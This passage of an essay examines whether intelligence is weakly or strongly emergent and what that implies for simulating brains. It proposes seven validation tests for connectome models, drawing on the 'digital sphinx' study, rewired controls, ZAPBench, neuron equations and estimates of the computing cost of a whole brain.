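In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024), Jessica Wilson, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, defines both kinds of emergence by what things can cause. In both, a higher-level feature depends at every moment on a lower-level one. It is strongly emergent if it also has at least one causal power that the lower-level feature lacks, and weakly emergent if it has only some of the lower-level feature's powers and no new ones. Thirst, for example, can make a person reach for a drink, while the underlying brain state can do that and much else. Wilson thinks gliders are plausibly weakly emergent, but that the need to calculate their course step by step does not by itself show that anything exists over and above the parts.

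### The charge that the word is empty

All these definitions are narrower than the everyday one, under which any high-level behaviour is emergent if it arises from the interaction of many low-level elements. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this definition, taken literally, fits everything in the universe above the level of single quarks. Calling a market crash emergent would then tell us only that it isn't a quark, which doesn't explain the crash.

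Yudkowsky said he had lost count of the people who told him that intelligence is emergent as if that explained it. Someone who learns this can make no new predictions about how minds behave. He suggested deleting "emergent" from a sentence to see whether anything is lost, or replacing it with "magical". He accepted saying that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, because quantum electrodynamics is a detailed model of those interactions that people can judge on its merits, but he objected to using the noun "emergence" when there is no model.

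The charge is correct about the loose sense of the word, and the philosophers agree. Bedau calls breadth the greatest weakness of nominal emergence. The complaint that the word fits everything does not apply to his own definition, weak emergence. In Spreading Life, another of his examples, a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell therefore grows into a square with sides of 2*t* + 1 cells after *t* steps. The square is not weakly emergent, because the formula makes simulation unnecessary.

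The complaint about prediction is harder to answer. Someone who knows that the R pentomino's behaviour is weakly emergent still can't predict the number 1,103. They know only that they will have to run the pattern to find it.

### Two replies

A defender of the word can answer that it rules something out. To call a bee colony's order emergent is to deny that the queen directs it, and to call life emergent, in Broad's sense, is to deny that living bodies contain an entelechy. Similarly, to call intelligence emergent is to deny that a master cell or a soul does the thinking. A scientist could in principle discover such a thing, so the claim rules out some observations, and Yudkowsky's charge is too strong against this use of the word.

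The reply does little to support the case for brain simulation, however. Most people who argue about simulated brains already agree that the brain has no such ingredient, and Mandelbaum grants physicalism at the outset. Ruling out the master cell and the soul does not rule out any theory of how neurons produce intelligence.

The more ambitious reply is that scientists can measure emergence. Rizi (2026), in *What is emergence, after all?*, says that emergence occurs when one can ignore most of a system's details and still predict what it will do. Temperature, for example, replaces the speeds of all the particles in a gas with one average, which fluctuates by a fraction of about 1/√*N* for *N* particles. With a trillion particles the fluctuation is one part in a million, but with four it is a half, and temperature is nearly useless. A fridge magnet has a sharp threshold at about 450 °C, where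 the alignment of its electrons falls to zero.

Rizi's example of herd immunity shows what a real prediction requires. Suppose one person with measles would infect about 15 others if nobody were immune. If a fraction *p* of the population is immune and people mix at random, that person infects 15 × (1 − *p*) others. An outbreak dies away when this number is below 1, so the threshold for herd immunity is *p* = 1 − 1/15, or about 93%. If measles kept spreading through a randomly mixing population that was 98% immune, the model would be wrong. Real people meet in clusters, so the threshold also depends on who is immune and who meets whom.

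These examples answer Yudkowsky, but with the specific models he had already allowed. The formula comes from assumptions about infection and mixing, and would be just as good if nobody had called the result emergent. Rizi accepts much of the criticism of the word. He compares many scientific authors to an art teacher who couldn't draw hooves, so he hid a horse's lower legs in tall grass.

Other researchers have tried to build general measures of emergence. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas and colleagues (2020) proposed a mathematical theory of how a system's large-scale features relate to the dynamics of its parts. They tried it on the Game of Life, a model of flocking birds and recordings of brain activity. The theory has to be applied to a chosen large-scale feature, and it isn't clear what that feature should be for intelligence. Rizi says that there is no universal recipe for finding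 the right large-scale variables, and warns that brain activity can statistically resemble that of a system at a threshold even when the brain isn't at one. According to *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a 2024 survey of such measures, scientists still have no unified understanding of emergence. Nobody has offered a threshold for intelligence comparable to the 93% for measles.

*“Emergence” isn’t an explanation, it’s a prayer*, an essay by a blogger who writes as cardboarddreams, applies the charge directly to brain simulation. It distinguishes between saying that intelligence emerged from neurons, which people have observed, and predicting that it will emerge from a new system. The essay accuses the Human Brain Project of using the observation to justify the prediction. It goes too far in claiming that nobody could predict an emergent property from the lower level, since anyone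 can predict the glider by following the rules. But the distinction is sound, because people who have seen one arrangement of neurons produce intelligence know much less about what a different arrangement will do.

### Why consciousness is the usual candidate

Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain apparently could not deduce what it is like to see red, and that it seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to this one in which nobody has any experience. He nevertheless expects a physical duplicate of a person to be conscious, because he believes that additional laws of nature link brain states to experiences.

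The same arguments do not arise for intelligence, because it is a matter of what a system does. Chalmers imagines a being of unlimited intellect who knows all the physical facts. If that being knew how every particle in a chess player's body and surroundings moved, it could deduce which pieces she moved and whether she won. By watching her in many unfamiliar situations, it could deduce how often she reached her goals. Nothing would then remain to deduce about her intelligence as a capacity to act. But Chalmers thinks the physical facts would not settle whether winning felt like anything to her.

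Chalmers also distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour. A new quality might appear in a brain without changing what any particle does, in which case a complete simulation would behave exactly as the brain does, whether or not it felt anything. Simulation would fail to reproduce intelligent behaviour only if the emergent quality also changed what the particles do. Chalmers does not know whether this happens, but thinks quantum mechanics is the most likely place for it.

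Wilson doubts his case for consciousness. She argues that the colour-blind scientist does not know every physical fact, because some physical facts may be knowable only by having the experience. She also denies that being able to imagine a world without experience is good evidence that one is possible. But she argues that free will is strongly emergent. This would matter more for simulation, because choices move arms and legs. If she is right, a model of the neurons alone would leave out some causes of human actions, though it is unclear how much problem-solving depends on them.

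### Kim's problem of two causes

Anyone who thinks that a mind is real and distinct from its neurons has to explain how the mind can cause anything, a problem that the philosopher Jaegwon Kim made famous. Suppose that a thirsty woman reaches for a glass of water. Her thirst depends on a state of her brain. Her reaching is a physical event, so it has a physical cause, presumably the same brain state. If her thirst also caused it, the reaching had two causes, each sufficient on its own, like a window that two rocks hit at the same moment. Such coincidences happen, but not every time a thirsty person reaches for water. So the brain state seems to cause the reaching, and the thirst seems to cause nothing.

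Wilson breaks the problem into six premises and notes that each has opponents. The table's last column shows what would follow for a simulation that included all the brain's lower-level physical causes and nothing more.

| Premise | Who denies it | What the simulation would leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental states depend on physical states | Substance dualists | A nonphysical mind, which may affect behaviour |
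| Mental states are real | Eliminativists | Nothing |
| Mental states have effects | Epiphenomenalists | Perhaps the experience, but no cause of behaviour |
| Mental states are distinct from physical states | Reductive physicalists, including Kim | Nothing |
| Every physical effect has a purely physical cause | Strong emergentists | A cause of behaviour |
| Effects do not regularly have two sufficient causes | Weak emergentists | Nothing |

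Weak emergentists reply that the two causes do not compete. On Wilson's account, the thirst's power to move the arm is one of the brain state's powers, so only one power is at work. Similarly, when a plane's wheels touch the runway, the plane touches it too, but there is only one landing.

Bedau makes a similar point with a glider gun, a pattern in the Game of Life that regularly produces new gliders. One such gun produces a glider every 46 steps, so a cell in the gliders' path comes alive for four steps, stays dead for 42, and then comes alive again. The gun causes this rhythm, although it consists only of cells obeying the ordinary rules.

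Strong emergentists' answer requires a bolder claim, that physics does not account for every physical event. This makes their view testable, at least in principle. Wilson points out that physicists inferred the weak nuclear force after radioactive decay seemed to violate conservation laws, and she thinks similar anomalies could reveal a strongly emergent power. Rizi places strong emergence outside the scientific method, which seems hasty if experiments could find such anomalies. But Bedau found no evidence that strong emergence plays any part in current science, and complained that its defenders kept returning to one account of consciousness from decades earlier.

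### What this means for a simulated brain

If intelligence were strongly emergent, a model might not think even if it matched everything that could be learned by studying neurons alone or in small groups. Its builders would have to study whole brains to discover the extra law, as Broad thought chemists had to study salt itself, so they could no longer skip the work of understanding the whole. Once they had found the law, they could add it to the program, unless no computer could calculate its effects.

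If intelligence is weakly emergent, then by definition a correct simulation will show it. Bedau's derivation starts from all the facts about the parts: their states, the rules they follow, any outside input and any chance events. Knowing that intelligence is weakly emergent does not help a builder decide whether to model neurons, synapses or molecules, how many to include, or how accurate their rules must be.

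Two variants of the Game of Life show how much can depend on the rules. If living cells survive only with exactly three living neighbours, and the rule for birth stays the same, every pattern Bedau describes soon shrinks to a few small, stable or blinking remnants. If both birth and survival require exactly two living neighbours, almost every pattern spreads without limit as a chaotic mixture. Conway's rule lies between these two, and its gliders can carry signals in patterns that work as a general-purpose computer. A modeller who got the number of neighbours wrong by one would not get a computer, even with the same grid and starting cells.

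Other emergent phenomena tolerate errors much better. Bedau's example is a traffic jam, which forms once enough cars are on the road, whichever cars they are. If intelligence is like a traffic jam, a rough model of neurons may be enough, but if it is more like Conway's computer, small errors could destroy it. Both are weakly emergent, so knowing that intelligence is weakly emergent wouldn't settle which one it resembles.

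Calling something emergent does not justify simply adding more parts either, although engineers now speak of "emergent abilities" in larger language models. In an early attempt at a definition, Chalmers suggested that emergence happens when simple mechanisms, combined in simple ways, produce something complex and interesting. He noted that this would exclude many biological systems, because their organisation isn't simple. If a brain can think only because evolution and experience have arranged its neurons in a very particular way, a large number of neurons without that arrangement may do nothing of interest.

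Bedau's definition also makes success harder to forecast. If intelligence can be derived from neurons only by simulating them, nobody can know that a new model will be intelligent before running it. Markram therefore needed another reason to be confident in his promise of a talking hologram. He couldn't point to the intelligence of an original brain, because his model was built from averages rather than copied from a particular brain.

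## Fixing the tests before looking at the results

In 2026, neuroscientists at the University of Washington connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body, and the fly walked. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) presented the result in *The digital sphinx* as a warning to their own field. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, they posted the paper two weeks after Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and released a video of that brain controlling a virtual body.

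The sphinx runs in a loop with four steps:

1. The fly's body is a physics model with six jointed legs and 42 actuators that move them. Its 148 sensors measure the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles are changing.
2. A fixed random rule mixes the sensor readings and passes them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, whether a given neuron normally responds to touch, chemicals or posture.
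3. The signals spread through the worm's 302 neurons. The team took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses in the connectome, and its sign, excitatory or inhibitory, from the chemical that the sending neuron releases.
4. An artificial neural network reads the activity of the worm's motor neurons, squeezes it through a layer of 16 numbers and turns these into commands for the fly's legs. The legs move, and the sensors take new readings.

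Only the network in the fourth step learned anything. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The network earned reward for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies.

The sphinx's joint angles and leg coordination were highly realistic, but the model makes no biological sense. Worms have no legs and move by wiggling. A fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons of any kind. The leg sensors drove the worm's neurons up and down with each stride, which made the neurons look as if they were generating the rhythm of walking. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have done just as well in place of the worm's, because all the learning took place in the trained network that read the worm neurons' output. Engineers already use random networks this way, in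 a method called reservoir computing.

Probability theory gives the general reason why the walking proved nothing. Seeing a model walk changes the odds that it is right by the following rule:

odds after = odds before × P(walks, if the model is right) / P(walks, if the model is wrong)

If training would make both a right model and a wrong one walk 95% of the time, the fraction equals 1, and the video doesn't change the odds. Good evidence needs a small denominator, which means a task that a wrong model would probably fail.

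The three reviewers whose reports eLife published with *The digital sphinx* accepted the warning but not every part of the argument. One said the team had only asserted that a random network would do as well, and asked them to try a random network, a shuffled connectome or some simpler system. Another noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the trained network may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. The third made a similar point about flies, whose walking is thought to depend on simple rhythm-generating circuits, and suspected that the worm's wiring would do worse at a task such as visual navigation. This reviewer also asked how anyone would have noticed that the model was useless if the team had used a fly's brain and connected its senses correctly.

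Seven tests would help to answer that question, and they apply equally well to a model of a mouse or a human brain.

| Test | The failure it catches |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The builders write down the criterion for success before they run the model. | Redefining success to fit whatever the model did |
| 2. The builders declare every parameter they fitted, and fit none of them to the behaviour they claim. | Training the answer into the model and then reporting it as a discovery |
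| 3. A rewired control fails. | Crediting the wiring with something that any similar network could do |
| 4. The model predicts responses to interventions and situations it was not built on. | Matching the recordings for the wrong reasons |
| 5. The link to the body could not produce the behaviour alone. | Crediting the brain model with the work of a decoder or a pre-programmed body |
| 6. The behaviour generalises, and the model can learn. | Mistaking a reflex or a replay for intelligence |
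| 7. More detail or scale measurably improves the score. | Adding detail that does nothing, or blaming every failure on missing detail |

### Criteria and fitted parameters

Markram's hologram shows why researchers should set the criterion first. He promised a model that could hold a conversation, and ten years later he described a test bed for hypotheses. Other projects also leave themselves free to change their goals. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026), a proposal to build neuron models from detailed molecular images of brain tissue, concedes that such a programme risks becoming unfalsifiable without explicit targets. One of its example targets is predicting a neuron's firing rate under a specified disturbance.

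The criterion also needs a tolerance. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, studied a simulated walking circuit that other researchers had cut down to 148 neurons. They silenced neurons and measured how far a walking score between 0 and 1 fell, then checked the surviving circuits on parameter values they had set aside. When they allowed an average fall of 0.05, the published circuit was the only one of its size they found that passed. When they allowed 0.10, different circuits of 148 or 149 neurons also passed. A researcher who chose the tolerance after seeing these results could report either that the circuit was unique or that it was one of several.

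Test 2 is necessary because a connectome leaves so much out. A working model also needs to know how excitable each type of cell is, how strong each synaptic contact is and how fast the connections change. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, therefore describes a simulation built from a wiring diagram as a twin of the wiring under assumed dynamics, not of the living brain. Modellers can safely fit the missing values as long as they aren't fitting them to the result they later claim. Suppose a modeller adjusts the cells until they fire at the rates seen in recordings, and then finds that the model can follow an odour to its source. That is a real discovery, because the fitting didn't involve odours. If the modeller had adjusted the cells until the model followed the odour, its success would show only that the cells could be adjusted to produce that behaviour.

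The sphinx fails this test because it was rewarded for walking like a fly. One of the eLife reviewers added that any model with many adjustable parameters, not just one trained by reinforcement learning, can match a simple behaviour without being right.

### Rewired controls

To make a rewired control, researchers usually pick two connections, from A to B and from C to D, and replace them with connections from A to D and from C to B. After many such swaps, every neuron has as many inputs and outputs as before, but most of its partners are different. If the rewired network performs as well as the original, the exact wiring was not responsible for the performance.

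The answer can differ from one property to another. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) compares the wiring of a fly larva with rewired versions that keep the same connection counts and strengths. The overall size of the network's response depended only on those counts and strengths, while how it routed different inputs depended on the exact wiring. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), a fly connectome at first seemed better than random networks, but it lost that advantage against rewired networks that kept each neuron's number of connections and started training under matched conditions. This held across five rewired networks, each trained three times.

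Researchers also have to decide which features of the real wiring a control should keep. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) compares real and randomised wiring as starting points for simulated evolution, and its conclusion depended on how the control handled the connections at the sensory and motor ends. A control that destroys the route from the eyes to the legs will perform badly for reasons that have little to do with the rest of the brain.

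Tuning also introduces a bias. Modellers often adjust the unmeasured parameters until the real wiring works, then run the rewired networks with the same values. Liu (2026) proves in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that if the wiring makes no difference, keeping only the settings where the real network scores well can never bias the comparison toward the rewired one. Suppose, for example, that at each setting the real and rewired networks succeed independently with probability one half. Among the settings that the modellers keep, the real network always succeeds and the rewired one succeeds half the time, so selection alone creates a gap of 50 percentage points.

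Liu's remedy is to tune each network separately and allow only parameter values that fit independent measurements. In a model of how the fly's mushroom body learns odours, the real output wiring was 0.09 more accurate than a shuffled version, whether the two shared their tuning or Liu tuned them separately. When Liu allowed only values consistent with the fly's physiology, the real wiring was 0.09 less accurate. At the proportion of active cells that imaging implies, the model with the real wiring could not learn at all, which suggests a fault in the model. Other claims held in every version of the comparison, including one about the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the rewired control separately within measured limits, and the model with the real wiring has to work within those limits too.

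### Interventions

A model can reproduce everything in a recording and still be wrong about what the brain would do if someone disturbed it. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, show this with a system whose state *x* changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = *cx* − *ax*³ + *d* + *bu*, plus noise

Here *u* is an input that the experimenter controls, and *b* is how strongly the system responds to it. Without an input, the term *bu* is zero, so no recording of the undisturbed system, however long, contains any information about *b*.

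If *a* and *c* are 1, *d* is 0 and we ignore the noise, the system settles at either −1 or +1. A lasting input *u* moves it from −1 to +1 only if *bu* exceeds the strongest pull back towards −1, which is about 0.385. An input of 0.5 therefore moves a system with *b* = 1, where *bu* is 0.5, but not one with *b* = 0.5, where *bu* is 0.25. Someone who had only watched the two systems undisturbed could not have told them apart.

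García Alanis and colleagues then trained one network on undisturbed examples of 60 such systems and an identical network on examples that had received inputs. Given only two to five measurements from each of 20 new systems, the network that had seen inputs predicted their responses better. With more measurements, fitting the correct equation from scratch worked about as well. The experiment was easier than a real one, because the networks received exact rates of change instead of noisy brain recordings. A brain model could be tested in a similar way, by silencing or stimulating particular neurons, or presenting a situation missing from the data, and comparing the model's prediction with a real animal's response. The model should get the range of likely responses right, though it can't be expected to match every spike.

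### The link to the body

A simulated brain has to act through a body model, which may already have its own routines for actions such as walking and grooming. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which campaigns for rigorous validation of brain emulations, criticises Eon's fly on these grounds. The brain model only has to switch such routines on, so even a random signal can produce what looks like behaviour. A simple environment makes this worse, because there may be only one thing to do at each moment.

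Mahdavi and colleagues check for this by silencing every neuron except those that receive the stimulus and those that drive the movement. In a model of the fly's nerve cord, roughly its equivalent of a spinal cord, the score fell by only 0.051, so the task needed almost none of the other neurons. In a model of the whole central nervous system, the score fell by 0.746 and every run failed. The task would therefore be a poor test of the nerve cord model but a reasonable test of the whole-system model.

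For a model with a trained decoder, the equivalent test is to replace the brain with noise or a steady signal, retrain the decoder from scratch, and see whether the body still walks. The retraining matters because, as Liu explains, a decoder trained on one network will do badly with another.

### Generalising, learning and adding detail

Test 6 comes from the definition of intelligence, which covers both unfamiliar situations and learning. An eLife reviewer observed that imitating recorded behaviour may be computationally simple, and so of little cognitive interest even if every part of the model came from biology. A simulated worm would do better on this test if, after meeting an odour together with food, it later approached the odour and still found its way there when the source had been moved. The sphinx could not do this by changing its worm connections, because its builders had fixed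 them.

Test 7 follows from the claim that a detailed enough simulation would be intelligent. If the claim is true, a model with more of the relevant detail should do better, at least until further detail stops mattering. To check this, builders run the model on the same task with and without a particular detail, tune both versions equally hard and compare the scores. If they never do this, they can blame any failure on missing detail, and nobody can show that they are wrong.

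The walking circuit in *ApproxBrain* shows how much the answer depends on how the circuit is scored. Adding neurons beyond the published 148 did not change whether the circuit produced its walking rhythm. But adding one particular neuron brought the details of the rhythm closer to the original network's, reducing the measured difference from 0.414 to 0.373. To count that neuron as an improvement, a builder has to decide before the test that those details matter.

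### Two other yardsticks

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a different kind of standard. They call a model a "minimal brain emulation" if it reaches a set minimum on seven scales:

- how accurately it reproduces the connections;
- what share of the neurons it includes;
- how many cell types it distinguishes;
- how its connections change with experience;
- how realistic each neuron is;
- how it treats neuromodulation, the chemical signals that alter how whole groups of neurons behave;
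- how finely it divides time.

The scale for single neurons, for instance, rises from the simple units of artificial networks through point neurons to compartmental neurons. The phrase "whole brain" is also reserved for models that include at least 90% of an animal's neurons.

These scales rate what a model contains, while the seven tests assess what its results prove. Zanichelli and colleagues state explicitly that a model meeting the minimum is only a candidate and may not be accurate. A model could reach the top of every scale and still fail the tests, for example if its builders had connected its sensory inputs to the wrong cells. An artificial network with no biological detail could still generalise, learn and meet a criterion fixed in advance. The scales are most useful with test 7, because they list features that builders can add one at a time.

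The two standards overlap. A separate set of scales rates what a model does, including whether it copes with situations outside its training data and whether it learns over seconds, days or years. Zanichelli and colleagues also want future evaluations to include embodied behaviour and responses to controlled disturbances, because they think predicting neural activity is not enough.

The best-developed benchmark of that last kind uses zebrafish data. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain of one six-day-old larva for about two hours while showing it moving patterns and flashes in a virtual environment. They held its head still but left its tail free. Software then identified 71,721 neurons and traced each one's activity. A competing model is given either a few seconds or a few minutes of this activity and must predict the next half-minute. Its score is the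 average distance between the predicted and recorded activity. The team reserved a fifth of the data from each condition for testing and kept one whole condition out of training.

This benchmark easily satisfies test 1, because everyone knows the scoring method and the data in advance. It includes one unfamiliar situation, but no experiments that silence or stimulate neurons. A good score also needs careful interpretation. One baseline ignores recent activity and predicts each neuron's average response to whatever the fish is seeing. When models saw only a few seconds of activity and predicted the furthest point ahead, only 53 of 120 runs beat this baseline. The best predictions from a few seconds of activity came from a model that worked directly on the video and could combine information from many neurons. But when models saw several minutes of activity, one that treated every neuron separately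 did about as well as the video model.

If intelligence is what neurons do together, a model that leaves out all the interactions between them could hardly be intelligent. Yet the simpler model leaves them out and, with a long enough stretch of recording, can do well on this benchmark. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that average error is a very limited measure. They also don't know how low the error could go, because the brain is partly random and even a perfect model would make some mistakes. Any kind of model can enter, so the benchmark measures simulation and was never meant to certify an emulation.

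### Why understanding is not one of the tests

A study of a computer chip suggests that it would be wrong to add an eighth test requiring the builders to explain how their model works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, using a simulation that others had built by photographing the chip and tracing its wiring. The simulation tracked all 3,510 transistors and could run three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording analysed it as neuroscientists analyse brains.

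"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing a chip's transistors one at a time to see whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Each of those 385 performs some simple operation that a particular game happens to need, though a neuroscientist might have concluded that some were "Donkey Kong transistors". Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct part in setting it. The average activity of whole regions showed rhythms that looked like brain waves but meant very little. A method for detecting influences between regions found some and missed others. Another method identified the chip's clock and its memory read-write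 signal, but none of the methods came close to showing what an engineering student learns about how a processor works.

Jonas and Kording had complete data, perfect wiring and a working simulation of the processor, but their methods still did not give them a satisfying understanding of it. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a simulated brain will explain intelligence, but it lends some support to the premise of non-organicism, because the simulation ran the games without using their analyses. The simulation needed an accurate wiring diagram and a correct account of what one transistor does. Neurons are much harder to describe, since they vary in type and behave partly at random, while the chip's transistors are all of one type and behave predictably. Jonas and Kording urge caution in generalising from a processor to a brain. Their study still shows that a copy can work before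 anyone understands it, so the tests should judge what a model does and not how well its builders can explain it.

### Which tests a defender may reject

Someone who believes that any large enough structured computation would be intelligent has no reason to accept the rewired control, because on this view a rewired brain might be intelligent too, and they would welcome its success. The objection is fair, but if the rewired network does equally well, the result no longer supports the claim that copying a brain's wiring produces intelligence, and a builder could have saved the cost of the map. A defender of the copy claim can also say that a rewired network might pass an easy task even though the wiring matters for harder ones. In that case, the test needs a harder task.

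The ban on fitting parameters to the behaviour can also be challenged. Evolution and learning tuned real brains to behave successfully, and some modellers defend reinforcement learning as a stand-in for that process. This would justify training a model to walk, but not citing the walking as evidence that the biological parts are right. If the model then did something else it wasn't trained to do, that would be evidence of the permitted kind. A defender of the scale claim can go further and say that training is how a large network becomes intelligent. The fitting is then part of the theory, and the evidence has to come from tasks outside the training.

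A real fly's legs and muscles do some of the work of walking, so people who think that the body is part of the mind may object to test 5. But the test is aimed at work that the real body does not do, such as producing whole sequences of steps that a decoder has learned from recordings.

Requiring a simulation to learn is too strict for some purposes. A simulation for testing epilepsy drugs can succeed without learning. A model of a person with severe amnesia might solve unfamiliar problems while remembering none of them, and that would show a good deal of intelligence. But if a builder promises intelligence in the full sense, the simulation has to be able to learn.

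Test 7 is the test a defender has the best reason to reject. Intelligence might appear only when the last necessary ingredient is in place, just as a computer missing one vital part doesn't run at all. In the 6502, removing any one of those 1,560 transistors stopped every game. If so, scores would stay flat while builders added detail, and a long run of failures would not refute the claim. But scores would also stay flat if detail contributed nothing. A defender who expects a sudden jump therefore has to say in advance which ingredient will cause it and on which task, and has no evidence for the claim until the jump happens.

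## Choosing how much detail to simulate

A defender who wants to name the missing ingredient in advance first has to choose a level of detail. "Full detail" has no fixed meaning, because a modeller can nearly always make the model finer. The cells in Markram's model had realistic branches and ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane, but his team did not simulate the individual molecules inside the cells. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail.

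### Rate units and point neurons

The simplest model in wide use is the rate unit, the kind of neuron found in most artificial networks. It produces no spikes. Its output *r* is one number that stands for how often a cell fires:

*r* = *φ*(*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *b*)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the outputs of the units that feed into it, the *w*s are the strengths of those connections, *b* is a constant, and *φ* is a simple curve, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. A rate unit leaves out the timing of individual spikes.

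A point neuron does fire. The fly model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* uses the commonest version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, for all of its 127,400 cells. Each cell has a voltage *v* and a synaptic drive *g*, which change according to

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*)) / *T*,  d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

The resting voltage *V* is −52 millivolts (mV), *T* is 20 milliseconds (ms) and *τ* is 5 ms. A spike adds 0.275 mV to *g* for each excitatory synapse it crosses and subtracts 0.275 mV for each inhibitory one. Without input, *g* fades to zero and *v* returns to *V*. If *v* reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, *v* resets to −52 mV and the neuron does not respond to input for 2.2 ms.

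These constants determine how much input it takes to make a resting neuron fire. Suppose *N* excitatory synapses are active at the same instant.

1. The drive jumps to *g*₀ = 0.275 × *N* mV and then decays, so after *t* milliseconds it is *g*₀e^(−*t*/5).
2. Putting this into the first equation and solving gives the rise above rest: *v* − *V* = (*g*₀/3) × (e^(−*t*/20) − e^(−*t*/5)). The 3 comes from (20 − 5)/5.
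3. The rise is greatest when its slope is zero, which happens when e^(0.15*t*) = 4, or *t* ≈ 9.2 ms.
4. At that moment the bracket equals about 0.472, so the voltage has risen by 0.1575 × *g*₀.
5. The neuron has to climb 7 mV, from −52 to −45. So *g*₀ must be at least 7/0.1575 ≈ 44.4 mV, and *N* at least 44.4/0.275 ≈ 161.6.

A neuron needs 162 synapses active at once to fire. The mapped fly brain has about 390 synapses per neuron, so an average neuron needs roughly two-fifths of its inputs to fire it, if they are all excitatory. If 81 synapses are active and another 81 follow 20 ms later, the voltage rises by only about 5.3 mV and the neuron does not fire.

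In this model, however, any 162 excitatory synapses are enough, because each neuron is a single point and its inputs have no distance between them. Every cell also has the same resting voltage, threshold and time constants, and none fires without input. The model contains no electrical junctions between cells, no neurons that work without spikes and no long-range chemical signals.

### Ion channels, branches and molecules

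The point neuron's threshold is a rule that someone wrote down. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, working with the giant nerve fibre of the squid, described how a spike arises from the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *G*ₙₐ*m*³*h*(*V* − *E*ₙₐ) − *G*ₖ*n*⁴(*V* − *E*ₖ) − *G*ₗ(*V* − *E*ₗ)

d*m*/d*t* = *α*(*V*)(1 − *m*) − *β*(*V*)*m*, and likewise for *h* and *n*

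*V* is now the changing voltage, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge and *I* is the incoming current. The three subtracted terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each *G* is the maximum conductance of that type of channel, and each *E* is the voltage at which its current would stop. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* are the fractions of each kind of gate that are open. In the formula, a sodium channel has three gates of one kind and one of another, and all four must be open for it to conduct, so *m*³*h* is the fraction of sodium channels that conduct. Gates open at rate *α* and close at rate *β*, and both rates depend on the voltage and differ for each kind of gate.

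A spike then follows from the equations, with no separate rule for firing or resetting. A rise in voltage opens the *m* gates, and sodium flows in and raises the voltage further. A moment later the *h* gates shut and the *n* gates open, so potassium flows out and the voltage falls. In its basic form, the model still treats the whole cell as a single point with one voltage.

A compartmental model adds the cell's shape. The modeller divides the cell's branches, called dendrites, and its output fibre into pieces and gives each piece its own version of the equation. An added term, *K*(*V*₁ − *V*₂), represents the current between neighbouring pieces, which is proportional to the difference between their voltages. The position of a synapse therefore matters, especially if it has NMDA receptors. These receptors are channels that open fully only when the transmitter arrives while the local voltage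 is already raised, so several active synapses on one branch can reinforce each other in a way that scattered synapses can't.

The table shows how much computation one neuron's own equations require, according to the studies that Zanichelli and colleagues cite. The Izhikevich neuron, which adds a recovery variable to the voltage, can reproduce many firing patterns without representing any ion channels.

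| Model | What it tracks | What it leaves out | Operations per simulated ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point neuron | One voltage | Channels, shape | 4–40 |
| Izhikevich neuron | Voltage and recovery | Channels, shape | 10–40, or over a thousand in small time steps |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neuron | Voltage and channel gates | Shape, most chemistry | A few hundred to well over a thousand |
| Compartmental neuron | The same, in every piece | Most chemistry inside the cell | Rises with the number of pieces |
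| Molecular dynamics | Every atom | Very little | Out of reach for even one neuron |

Sandberg and Bostrom list levels more detailed than the compartmental neuron, which add first the concentrations of transmitters and metabolites, then proteins and gene activity, then the positions of molecules. Atomic simulations usually cover less than a millionth of a second, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or even seconds to open or close. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect atomic simulations to contribute indirectly, by supplying numbers for coarser models.

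### What a whole brain would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The low end is for a point neuron with simple synapses, and the high end is for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron with five compartments and synapses that weaken with repeated use. A point neuron's own equation needs at most 40,000 operations a second, about an eighth of the lower figure, so the synapses must account for most of the rest.

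Multiplying by the number of neurons gives the cost of running a whole brain in real time:

| | Mouse, 70 million neurons | Human, 86 billion neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point neurons, operations per second | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Five-compartment neurons, operations per second | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Memory | 1.05 to 2.1 terabytes | 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes |

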